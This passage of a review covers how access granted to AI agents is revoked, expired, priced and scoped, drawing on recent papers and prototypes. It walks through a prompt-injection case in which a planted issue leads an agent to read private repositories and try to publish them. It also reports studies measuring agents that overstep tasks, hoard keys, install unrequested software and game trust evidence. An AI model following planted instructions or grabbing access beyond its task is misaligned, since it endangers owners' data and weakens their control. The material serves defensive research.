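The ledger for successors puts revocations and payments in a single order, so every payment comes either before or after a revocation. Outside services have no shared order. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an owner who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But the task has already left a message in a remote queue, and another worker can still pick it up and complete a reservation.

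To prevent this, each service must set up its own barrier against the old grant and account for everything it accepted before then. If a service cannot provide that record, the owner must treat the result as unknown, no matter how long they wait. In a small set of tests, late actions got through when the owner only cancelled the task or only revoked the grant centrally. Adding a barrier at the service blocked them.

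An agent can also receive authority from more than one parent. Suppose the purchasing agent and a travel agent use the same payments agent, which has its own helper. If the purchasing mandate ends, revoking everything below the purchasing agent would also interrupt the travel agent's work.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat authority as a network of links that starts from trusted sources. Revoking a link *e* from network *G* should remove exactly these agents:

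Agents reachable in *G* − agents still reachable after removing *e*

The payments agent and its helper keep their authority here because they are still reachable through the travel agent. If both parents' mandates end together, the system must remove both links before checking which agents are still reachable. If it checked each link separately, it would find a route through the other each time and revoke nobody's authority.

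Liu and colleagues tested this rule on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. The runs repeated 25 set-ups 20 times each, so they are better evidence of the software's reliability than of how common shared agents are. In all 320 revocations where a shared agent still had another valid parent, VERA left the agent active, whereas revoking everything below the broken link shut it down.

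The opposite error also occurred when revocation stopped at the boundary of one organisation's systems and missed agents elsewhere that should have lost access. VERA identifies who should lose authority, but it does not deliver the revocation to the services involved or track budgets.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), written at the security company SentinelOne, describes a scheme in which every helper must attach a recent signed message from its parent, called a heartbeat, when it asks for access. The parent issues a new heartbeat at regular intervals. If it stops, its descendants lose access once their last heartbeats are too old, even if the service they are using cannot contact a central authority.

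The longest possible delay is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, access lasts at most 40 seconds if the clocks agree. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70 seconds. An ordinary one-hour token could keep working for up to 3,600 seconds. The method also assumes that nobody steals the parent's signing key, since a thief could keep issuing heartbeats.

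Deochake stopped the top agent in a hierarchy of 49, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. In another test, five workers carried on after their parent stopped. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and then none.

Zhu and Wang's broker would refuse the first new request after a revocation, but it has to reach an up-to-date ledger for every protected action and must refuse the action if it cannot. Heartbeats keep working through a network failure, but descendants can still act for a short period after a revocation. A fast agent can do a lot in 12 seconds, and Deochake's method does not limit how much it spends in that time, so the owner would still need a separate budget.

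## Design models: expiring grants and permissions with a price

Engineers often make a program's access expire by giving it an access token that lasts one hour, the kind Deochake compared with heartbeats. A thief who copies the token can use it for an hour at most. GitHub, for example, lets an app obtain one-hour tokens that work only for named repositories, as Parkinson and colleagues mention.

### How a one-hour token becomes standing access

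Many jobs last longer than an hour, and few users would put up with logging in again every time an access token expired. Many services therefore also issue a refresh token, which lasts much longer, sometimes until somebody revokes it. When the access token is about to expire, the program sends the refresh token to the service and gets a new access token without the user having to do anything.

Suppose an employee approves the purchasing agent's read access to the supplier database on March 1, and the database uses one-hour access tokens. By the end of the month, the agent's software has used about 744 tokens on that single approval. Half an hour into April, it requests another. The request proves only that the software has a valid refresh token, not that anybody has renewed the mandate. The agent now has standing access, even though each access token lasts no more than an hour.

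Deleting the current access token at the end of the mandate would achieve little, because the refresh token can replace it. The company has to revoke the refresh token, and some services would still accept the last access token until its one-hour lifetime ended. Similarly, a GitHub app can request new tokens with its private key, so somebody has to withdraw the key or uninstall the app.

To make access end with the mandate, the service that issues the tokens would have to check the mandate at every refresh. It would then refuse the first refresh request in April, and the agent would lose access within an hour of the mandate ending.

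Spending limits inside tokens have a similar weakness. Under the identity protocol in *AIP* (2026), one agent can give another a token with a budget of, say, 50 cents. The token records this limit but not how much has been spent, and the program that checks the token does not add up earlier payments. The system that runs the agents has to keep the total.

The payment system in *APEX* (2026) uses single-use payment tokens and keeps a running total of the day's spending. It refuses any payment that would take the total above a set limit, which is 100 units in the current version. The total resets every day, so an agent could spend 3,100 units in March. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) adds that if two machines sharing a budget can spend the same unit, the budget is only a form of monitoring.

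### Payment authorisations with a cap and an end date

Under the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, the user signs a document that sets the spending limit and the end date. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in. The alliance's working groups are still developing it, according to the version 0.2 *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2 calls the signed document a "mandate", but "authorisation" is clearer here because the document authorises only payments.

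If the user will not be present for the purchase, the agent drafts an open authorisation listing conditions such as the highest price and the permitted sellers. The user approves it on a screen that no language model controls. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed authorisation for that one payment, and the payment firms check that authorisation against the user's conditions.

The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a cap of $200, names one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 payment thirteen seconds after the authorisation begins.

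An authorisation can also cover repeated payments, for example one a month for twelve months, with a limit on the total that never resets. If the company signed one authorisation for a year with a budget of $12,000, the $360 that the purchasing agent left unspent in March would still be available in April. The $360 would lapse if the company instead signed a new authorisation every month, with a budget of $1,000 and payment dates limited to that month.

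AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, but doesn't require one. It also bars the agent from presenting another open authorisation until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which would stop it from paying again after a lost reply. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the company can't rely on the agent to follow this rule, and the payment firms need to keep their own count. Version 0.2 doesn't cover passing an authorisation from one agent to another.

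### Elastic least privilege

A fixed end date doesn't help an owner decide how much access to grant. A coding agent may need to read one project in the morning and change another in the afternoon. If the owner grants both permissions for the whole day, the agent has more access than it needs for most of that time. If the agent has to ask each time it needs access, the owner may start approving requests without much thought.

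In an October 2026 paper, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent borrows permissions and each loan draws on a limited budget. They have not built the system or run an experiment, and the paper's worked example comes from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea.

The agent always has a baseline, a small set of permissions that cost nothing. The owner also sets an envelope, which contains everything the agent may borrow without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which lists operations and combinations that the agent may never have.

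The main forbidden combination comes from a rule that Meta published in 2025. It has three properties:

- untrusted input, such as a public web page or an email from a stranger
- sensitive data, such as private code
- a way to send information out or change something

An agent that can read content from strangers, access private data and publish could follow a planted instruction to collect that data and publish it. An agent with only two of these permissions is less dangerous. For example, an agent that can read strangers' emails and private code but can't publish anything couldn't leak the code this way.

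A program called the issuer approves each request and hands out the credentials. It gives every permission above the baseline a weight, and the paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The price per minute is:

Cost rate = s × sum of (h × weight) over all borrowed permissions

The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination:

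s = 1 / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the combination that the agent would have if the request were granted. With one of the three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The third would make the price infinite, but the issuer refuses that request before calculating a price. The multiplier applies to everything the agent has borrowed, so one risky addition raises the price of all its other permissions.

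The other multiplier, h, discourages repeated requests:

h = 1 + λ × sum of 2^(−age / T) over all earlier requests

In the paper's example, λ (lambda) is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so a request the agent made a moment ago adds 0.25 to h and one it made half an hour ago adds 0.125. Refused requests also count. The issuer fixes each permission's h when granting that permission.

Each lease lasts at most 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, so the agent can borrow read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for under seven minutes. The budget refills continuously up to a maximum. When the lease ends or the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws the credential and access returns to the baseline, whether or not the agent cooperates. The agent can also give access back early to conserve its budget.

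The agent's planner, which chooses its next step, receives the price of each option and the current charge for the agent's unused permissions. If the agent needs something inside the envelope but the budget can't cover it, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve extra credit for that request alone.

### Fixing a build and resisting an attack

In the paper's example, a user has a public repository, A, and 48 private ones, and contributes to another public repository, D. The agent's baseline lets it read the issues (bug reports and requests) in A and D. Anybody can post an issue, so the agent already has untrusted input, one of the three forbidden properties. Its budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover all the agent's loans for another ten minutes without a refill.

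At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build, the automated process that turns code into a working program. Reading A's code would cost 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing it would cost 12, because the weights add up to 4 and writing to a public repository adds a second property, which raises s to 3.

The agent first borrows only read access and looks for the fault for six minutes. It then borrows write access, which brings the cost to 14 units a minute because this is its second request. Six minutes later it finishes and returns both permissions. The whole job costs 93 units. If the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have paid 240 units and had write access for more than three times as long.

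The attack begins at minute 90, when the agent is summarising the issues in D. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 | The agent borrows read access to a private repository, which costs 3.5 units a minute. It asks for one more each minute. |
| 96 | It tries to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on D, which would publish the code. The issuer refuses, because this would complete the forbidden combination. |
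| 99 | It borrows an eighth private repository. The total cost is now 49.3 units a minute. |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth. The issuer asks the owner, and adds the next 21 requests to the same message. |
| Just after 110 | The budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. |
| 125 | It tries again to open a pull request, and the issuer refuses again. |
| 130 | The request to the owner expires without an answer. |

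With the paper's settings, the ninth request fails because the agent has about 450 units left at minute 100, and ten minutes with nine repositories would cost nearly 590. Without the surcharge for repeated requests, nine repositories would cost only 27 units a minute, or 270 for the ten minutes, which the agent could afford.

The owner gets one strange message about an agent requesting access to 22 private repositories to summarise public issues. The owner is more likely to notice this than 22 ordinary-looking requests. The budget also ends the access 42 to 49 minutes before the leases would have expired.

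The agent could still read eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each, which is more than enough time to copy them. The ceiling prevented the leak, and would have done so with any budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend that owners put anything irreversible under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

### Why the agent stays restricted after access ends

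The second attempt to publish fails even though the agent lost its access to private code 15 minutes earlier. The text it read may still be in its context, the working memory the language model uses for its next step. The issuer therefore counts every property the agent has had since the session began, and ends the session only when somebody discards that context. The agent cannot start a new session, and any helper it creates inherits the same properties.

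This rule also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read both public issues and private code cannot copy any of that code into a public repository, even if the user wants it to. The owner would have to approve an exception, or have a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

Renewal can undermine the protection. If the purchasing agent reads confidential prices in March and keeps notes, a new session in April would start without the "sensitive data" property, even though the notes would still contain the prices. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the agent's memory disappears when the session ends. They also acknowledge that the method can't track information the agent has passed to someone else.

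### What the budget guarantees

For any period, the budget limits the total of weight multiplied by time:

Borrowed weight × minutes ≤ budget at the start + refill during the period + extra credit from the owner

The multipliers s and h are never below 1, so the agent spends at least the basic weight. With a full budget of 600 and a refill of 5 a minute, it can spend at most 900 in an hour. That is enough for five write permissions for the whole hour if both multipliers stay at 1, and for fewer if they rise.

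The guarantee holds whatever the agent does, but only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. Zhu and Wang's broker depends on the same condition. A tool that keeps its own password is outside the system. Revocation also takes time to reach every service, and the agent can exceed the limit during that delay. Parkinson and colleagues note that any metered budget would give the same guarantee. The multipliers affect only what the agent can buy with the budget.

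A refilling budget limits how much access an agent has at once much more than how long it keeps that access. In the paper's example, read access to A's code is priced at 1.5 units a minute and the budget gains 5. An agent could renew that lease every hour throughout March and its budget would stay full, because the surcharge for repeated requests would raise the price to only about 1.6 units. As with the refresh token, the agent would have standing access made up of one-hour leases. An owner who wants this access to end with the mandate has to remove it from the envelope on March 31.

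Write access is harder to keep. At 12 units a minute for reading and writing, a full budget would last less than an hour and a half.

### How borrowed access can become permanent

Parkinson and colleagues also describe an approved way to make borrowed access permanent. If an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. The paper leaves the threshold open, so an owner might choose eight of the last ten tasks, for example. Once added, the permission has no end date, and the agent no longer pays for it.

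This saves time when the need is real, such as when the purchasing agent has to read the supplier database every month. But the system counts how often the agent borrowed a permission, not how often it needed to, so an agent that habitually borrows too much would produce the same evidence as one with a real need.

The proposal has some safeguards. The owner must approve each addition, the new baseline must stay within the ceiling, and the organisation can forbid permanent access to things that an agent may borrow briefly. The system also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a series of reasonable additions can still leave an agent with far too much access. An owner who renews a mandate every month would need to compare the baseline with the original one, because comparing it with last month's would show only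 the latest small change.

The paper leaves the central question, whether agents would respond to prices at all, to future experiments. A planner might ignore prices, or it might limit its access so much that it failed to finish its task. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that get no information about cost, an instruction to use as little access as possible, visible prices, or visible prices plus an enforced budget. If prices worked only with an enforced budget, the system's value would come from its limits rather than from the information it gives the planner.

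### Risk tokens and the rush to spend

The idea of charging for access was first proposed for people. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, studied how the department shares secrets. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) reported the panel's argument that the government should decide how much risk it can accept, such as the loss of a certain number of secret documents a year, and then share information until it reaches that level of risk. The panel thought minimising risk was a mistake, because the only way to reach zero is to stop all operations.

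The panel also wanted the risk to depend on how somebody uses a document as well as what it contains. Its report, quoted in The Washington Times (2004), described showing a document once on a secure screen as less risky than handing the same person a paper copy. In JASON's proposal, as Parkinson and colleagues describe it, one token would cover the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and employees could receive a new supply each year.

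Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013) developed a similar idea in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* for workplaces such as hospitals, where staff sometimes urgently need records that their job doesn't normally let them open. They cite research on eight Norwegian hospitals where 17 percent of record accesses went through an emergency override, too many for anybody to check.

In their model, a user can open records outside their role but pays more. In one example, an intern has 200 units a week and pays 35 for a task that would cost an authorised colleague 7, because the administrator has set the price at five times the normal rate. For combinations that no single person should have, the multiplier is infinite, an early version of Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling. The administrator can also cut a user's budget if there are signs of misuse.

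Unspent units expire at the end of each period. Otherwise an intern who spent nothing for a year could save 10,400 units and use them to copy many records at once. But an expiry date gives people a reason to spend what they have left. Salim and colleagues asked whether some users would go on a "spending spree" before the deadline, and whether others would avoid opening records they need in case something more important came up later. They proposed a study of how people would react but did not carry it out.

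Parkinson and colleagues expect this to matter less for agents, partly because their budget refills continuously and has no single deadline. But their design still has a small version of the problem. Once the budget is full, further refills are lost, so an agent that borrows read access for 1.5 units a minute would not end up with a larger budget by returning it, even though the planner would see a price for the unused access.

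A monthly budget of real money also creates a deadline. On March 31, the purchasing agent has $360 that will lapse at midnight. If it is told to keep the company well supplied, it has a reason to buy April's paper early or pay the cloud provider in advance. The early order leaves the company with paper, but the advance payment turns expiring money into computing credit that the agent can use in April. A budget that checks only the monthly total would allow that payment. The company could prevent this by forbidding advance payments or requiring approval for purchases in the last few days of a mandate.

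## Prototype tests: granting access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards

Parkinson and colleagues have not built their priced leases, but other researchers have tested simpler systems that give an agent access for a single task or part of one. The tests measure how much unnecessary access the systems remove and how often they leave the agent without access it needs.

### Predicting what a task needs

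Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that predicts the permissions an agent needs from a description of its task. A language model wrote 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments and labelled each with the permissions the task required, out of a possible 15. Independent expert labels agreed almost completely with the model's. Noyan trained the system on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

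The agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

- **The role limit** is a fixed list of what each department may use.
- **The classifier**, a small language model, reads the task description and gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1. In the recommended setting, a high-risk permission needs at least 0.8, a medium-risk one 0.6 and a low-risk one 0.4.
- **The prohibitions** break up dangerous pairs. For example, the system doesn't let an agent that can read a database also send web requests. The Data and Analytics department is exempt because the company's policy lets analysts combine the two.

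To measure exposure, Noyan counts a high-risk permission as 3 points, a medium-risk one as 2 and a low-risk one as 1. The 15 permissions total 31 points, and the score is the share of those points that the system withholds.

For example, an analyst's agent might have to read a database and fetch live figures from a website. Both permissions are high-risk, so the task needs 6 points. The department's role limit allows 22.

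| What the agent receives | Points granted | Exposure removed | Can it finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | Yes |
| Everything within the role limit | 22 | 29% | Yes |
| The two it needs, plus a medium-risk extra | 8 | 74% | Yes |
| Exactly the two it needs | 6 | 81% | Yes |
| Database access only | 3 | 90% | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | No |

Withholding web access makes the task impossible but raises the score from 81 to 90 percent. The score rises whenever access is removed, even when the task needs it, so it is of little use without the number of tasks that lost something they needed.

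### How much exposure the system removed

Across the 100 test tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the exposure. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4 percent. The prohibitions made no difference, because the classifier never let a forbidden pair through. When Noyan dropped the departmental exemptions, the rules took a permission away from seven tasks, and six of those removals were wrong.

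The classifier alone removed 84.2 percent of permissions and left 21 percent of tasks without at least one permission they needed. Adding the role limits removed only two more permissions in the whole test. The tasks needed both, so the extra 0.2 points of removal were all mistakes, and the share of tasks missing a needed permission rose to 23 percent.

A rough calculation from these figures shows that the exposure score is a poor measure of failures. The classifier granted an average of 4.89 points of exposure per task, of which 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least the other 4.36 points, plus at least 0.21 for the permissions that 21 of them lacked. A system that made no mistakes would remove at most about 85 percent of the exposure, barely more than the classifier, which left about a fifth of the tasks without permissions they needed.

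The baseline also exaggerates the benefit, because few careful companies would give every agent all 15 permissions. The reduction is still large compared with role limits, which many companies already use. The classifier removed 78 percent of the exposure that those limits left.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. Noyan tried six settings on the small model, RoBERTa-large, and on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model. These are some of the results:

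| Classifier and setting | Unneeded points per task | Tasks missing a permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 0.42 | 27% | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 0.53 | 21% | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 0.97 | 16% | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended | 0.91 | 14% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% | 0.70 |

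No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting's rate was 21 percent. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate for similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 30 percent, and even 14 percent misses the standard. Handling external email with a fixed list of rules reduced the measured rate to 18 percent, which still misses the standard by a wide margin.

Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the classifier. The permission "read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. Splitting it into narrower permissions might help, but a longer list would also give the classifier more chances to leave one out.

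No agent carried out any of these tasks. A real agent that lacked a permission might get stuck, ask a person for it, or find another way to do the job. All the task descriptions were legitimate. An attacker who could alter a description might cause the classifier to grant too much access, and Noyan leaves that test to future work.

### Withdrawing access when part of a job ends

Noyan's system decides what to grant before a task starts. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what happens when a system takes access back partway through a task. The title refers to access that an agent keeps after the part of the job that justified it has ended. Such access is a form of standing access that lasts minutes instead of months.

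Santos-Grueiro built a program called Portico that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Somebody writes a file of rules before each task, listing what the agent can use from the start, what it may request, what it may never touch and which events end each grant. In one example, the agent has to add a time limit to two connected files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
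2. It tries to read some packaging notes. Portico refuses, because the rules forbid it.
3. It requests the second file. The rules allow this, so Portico issues a handle, a credential that works only for that file and that grant.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
5. Portico cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options.
6. The agent tries the old handle again, and Portico refuses.

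Only a trusted event, such as a test that Portico ran itself or a person's decision, can end or reopen a grant. The agent can't do either by writing that it has finished or that it needs the file again. The owner's control over renewal works the same way when an agent can ask for another mandate but can't issue one to itself.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawal by comparing Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. The language model Qwen3-Coder 30B completed the task in all ten runs with each version. When the model then tried to reread the temporary file, Portico blocked every attempt and the other version allowed them all.

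In six further cases, a planted instruction told the model to misuse its old access to change a file, tamper with the version-control system or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded when the model kept that access, and none succeeded with Portico.

The design almost guarantees this result, since a system that never cancels a handle will keep accepting it. The tests confirm that Portico works and that the leftover access was usable. They don't measure how often an agent would use it unprompted, and Santos-Grueiro warns against reading the results as attack rates.

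Cancelling a handle doesn't erase the agent's memory of the file, so the agent can keep trying to access it. Santos-Grueiro tested whether hiding unavailable options would reduce these attempts. In one set of 20 runs, Portico blocked 67 forbidden requests with those options hidden and 84 when the model could see a wider range. In another set, it blocked 48 with them hidden and 39 with the wider range, so it is unclear whether hiding them helps.

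### What withdrawal costs in unfinished work

| Test | Completed with Portico | Completed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 37 coding tasks, five runs each | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185, with a fixed list of allowed tools |
| 14 tasks in real software projects | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14, without withdrawal |
| 42 further combinations of task and model in real projects | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42, without withdrawal |
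| Three tasks with each of three newer models | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9, without withdrawal |

The 19 extra failures in the first test can't all be attributed to withdrawal, because Portico also gave the agent less access to begin with. When the agent had only its starting permissions and no way to request more, it completed 21 percent of the runs. When it could request more, it completed 87 percent.

The fixed list achieved 97 percent, but the agent broke the task's rules in about 8 percent of those runs. The agent never broke them with Portico, but this result is less impressive because the same file of rules determined both what Portico allowed and what counted as a violation.

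The 42 combinations come closer to measuring the harm done by withdrawal itself. The 11 failures happened when the rules ended access too early, when they provided no way to reopen it, or when the model didn't request it again. In the 14 tasks in the second row, withdrawal did no harm, but it also brought no benefit, because the agent stayed within the rules even with full access.

Santos-Grueiro also sorted 80 unfinished runs by cause. In 30, Portico had blocked harmless reading or writing because the task contained suspicious material. The grant was too narrow in 20, the agent had no way to request what it needed in 15, and the model was erratic in the other 15. Better rules could probably prevent many of these failures, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long they take to write. The tests also leave out the time a person would need to approve a new grant. The only built-in delay is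 one extra step after each request, before the agent can use what it has received.

Santos-Grueiro points out that an unfinished task is at least easy to notice, while leftover access can go unnoticed when the task succeeds. This is a good argument for strict withdrawal when the leftover access is dangerous and a person is available to restore it. The argument is weaker for read access to a harmless file, where the owner would be left with an unfinished task and gain little security.

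### When the agent changes during a mandate

Portico ends a grant when part of the job is finished. An owner might also want a grant to end if the agent is no longer the one they approved. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call this the problem of authorization continuity. They offer a formal model but no prototype or experiment, so there are no results to compare with Portico's.

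In their model, a grant has a ceiling, a smaller set of permissions that are active at the start, and a list of changes that the grant can survive. The agent's software can propose a different set of active permissions at any time, but a monitor outside the agent's control keeps only those within the ceiling:

Active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

An agent can always give up a permission, but to gain one it needs evidence, such as a record of successful work. Only the user can raise the limit on its permissions, by issuing a new grant.

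The purchasing agent might keep its March grant after new notes are added to its memory, but not after a switch to a different language model. If the software supplier made that switch on March 20, the monitor would suspend the grant before the agent's next protected action, even though the agent's permissions had not changed. A grant with only an end date would continue until March 31.

Zhang and Zhang prove that a changing agent can't exceed its ceiling if the monitor controls every protected action and never underestimates what the agent can do. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, an agent might install a permitted software package and then edit a permitted setting, and the two changes together might open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang leave how to detect such combinations as an open problem.

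The model also shows why an agent's good record is a weak reason to trust it with more. An agent that needs ten successful orders before it can make larger purchases could place ten easy ones. The owner should assume that an agent can reach the ceiling if it can produce the required evidence itself. Evidence such as an outside audit, which the agent can't produce, supports a stricter limit.

Unless a rule removes them, earned permissions tend to accumulate until the agent holds every permission the ceiling allows, because its past successes count indefinitely. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping permissions that the agent hasn't used recently. This would reduce the access it usually has but not the maximum it could have, since it could earn the permissions back the same way.

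A proposed experiment would change agents during their tasks and count how often old grants remain in force, changed agents do something unauthorised, harmless changes interrupt work, and users have to approve a grant again. The last two counts would show how much the method disrupts work and burdens users, which nobody has yet measured.

### Months of renewals, busy owners and outside accounts

Noyan scored each task description separately, and Santos-Grueiro reset the project before each run. This makes the results easier to compare, but nothing can carry over, so the tests can't detect a slow build-up of accounts missed at every close-out.

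A test of renewals could take one agent through twelve mandates without a reset and list everything the agent could still use after each one. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking which unauthorised actions remain possible as well as what the agent did. An agent that ignored a leftover key in all twelve mandates would pass a test of its behaviour, but a successor or a thief could still use the key.

Neither set of experiments included an owner with other work to do. If an agent lacks a permission it needs for 21 percent of its tasks, and it handles 50 tasks a month, it would interrupt its owner about ten times a month. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but the figure gives little reason to think a busy owner would catch the unreasonable ones.

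An owner might also stop the interruptions by making each missing permission permanent. In Noyan's test, the missing permissions were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 types, so doing so could eventually give the agent back most of the access its role limit allows.

None of these measurements cover resources outside the company's systems. Portico can withdraw only access that passes through it, and Santos-Grueiro disabled the network or replaced outside servers with dummies. Noyan counts only permissions that the company grants. The purchasing agent could lose all of those permissions on March 31 and score 100 percent while its nightly price check kept running in the cloud account.

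## Behavioural experiments: do agents take more than a task needs?

If an agent took only what each task required, its owner would have little to recover at the end of a mandate. Researchers have tested how often agents take more, and their results range from almost never to more than 60 percent of the time. Much of this gap arises because the studies count different behaviours as going beyond the task.

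| Behaviour | What the purchasing agent might do in March | What could remain in April |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding for later use | Create a spare API key in case it needs one in April | The spare key |
| Convenience | Download the whole supplier database to look up one price, because that takes a single step | The data, if the agent keeps its notes |
| Misread scope | See April's shopping list and start ordering | The orders, and any accounts it opened to place them |

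Only hoarding fits the theory of instrumental convergence, but all three may leave something for the owner to clean up. An agent that uses an administrator's tool to correct one price because it is convenient takes an unnecessary risk, but it may have no more access afterwards than before.

### Ten tasks on one machine

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested seven language models as administrators of a Linux computer. Each run had ten tasks, such as setting up a web server or repairing a broken script. The model received the tasks one at a time, with up to 25 turns for each. The machine and the conversation carried over between tasks, so the model could reuse anything it had installed or saved.

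Each run therefore resembles ten renewed mandates, but only roughly, because no owner decided between tasks whether to continue and the model's access to the machine didn't end with each task. The model could also see the names of all ten tasks from the start, while a purchasing agent may not know whether there will be a mandate for April.

Azarm and colleagues looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Their tasks gave models opportunities to do this. For example, a model setting up secure remote login could also add its own key to the administrator's account, and that key would still work after the task ended.

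Each model completed ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The model received no warning, a warning that it would be terminated if it passed less than 70 percent of its tests, a warning that somebody would review its work for shortcuts, or both warnings. Another language model then read the logs and flagged power-seeking in 2.0 percent of tasks with no warning, 1.0 percent with only the termination warning, 2.1 percent with only the review warning, and 2.1 percent with both. Each condition had 700 tasks, so the difference between 1 and 2 percent is only seven tasks.

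After a correction for the judge's errors, the rates for each model were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, which makes its result of zero less impressive. It completed at most 43 percent of its tasks in any condition.

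The measure closest to carry-over is resource acquisition, which covers hoarding, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data. The judge scored this from 0 to 1, and the average score before correction was 0.0087. This is not the share of tasks in which a model hoarded something. GPT-5 mini accounted for about 60 percent of the total, although its overall rate of power-seeking was among the lowest.

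Even a low rate of overstepping can matter to an owner who uses an agent often. The corrected rate across all seven models was about 1.4 percent, so an agent that handled 50 tasks a month would overstep eight or nine times a year. The rate doesn't measure how many of those actions would leave something usable behind.

### When a mistake looks like power-seeking

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the test. It flagged 51 tasks. Two human reviewers checked all of these, along with 51 randomly chosen tasks that it had not flagged. They overturned 11 of the flags and found no missed cases. Azarm and colleagues used the results to correct the rates:

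Corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Specificity, the share of harmless tasks that the judge correctly cleared, was 0.996 (2,749 of 2,760). Sensitivity, the share of real cases that it caught, was assumed to be 1. The formula lowers the overall rate from 1.82 to 1.43 percent, or 40 of 2,800 tasks.

The sensitivity is the less certain of these two numbers, because nobody checked all 2,749 unflagged tasks. A random sample of 51 contained no missed cases, but that result is compatible with almost 6 percent of the unflagged tasks being missed cases. That would be about 160, four times the number confirmed. The reviewers then checked more tasks and again found none, which narrows the range, but the paper doesn't report how many they checked. In a separate test, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the instructions told a model to seek power. This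 shows that it can recognise blatant cases, but a spare key among dozens of legitimate commands would be harder to spot.

The correction also applies the same error rate to every model, so it can't remove mistakes concentrated in one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and then started another from the list, guessing what the new task involved from its name. In one run, it completed a log summary, then installed two programs and wrote a script for a data-processing job that nobody had requested. The judge counted this as an unauthorised change to the environment, one of its five kinds of power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues attribute such behaviour to hallucination, meaning that the model invented instructions.

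The distinction matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but it matters less for cleaning up, because the two programs and the script would still be on the machine at the next renewal, whatever the reason for installing them.

### Longer tasks and the threat of termination

The judge flagged 1.0 percent of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20. The increase remained when Azarm and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, so differences between tasks don't fully explain it. But a longer attempt also gives a model more chances to overstep. If the risk per turn were constant, an 18-turn attempt would have about four times the risk of one with four or five turns, which would explain much of the nearly ninefold rise.

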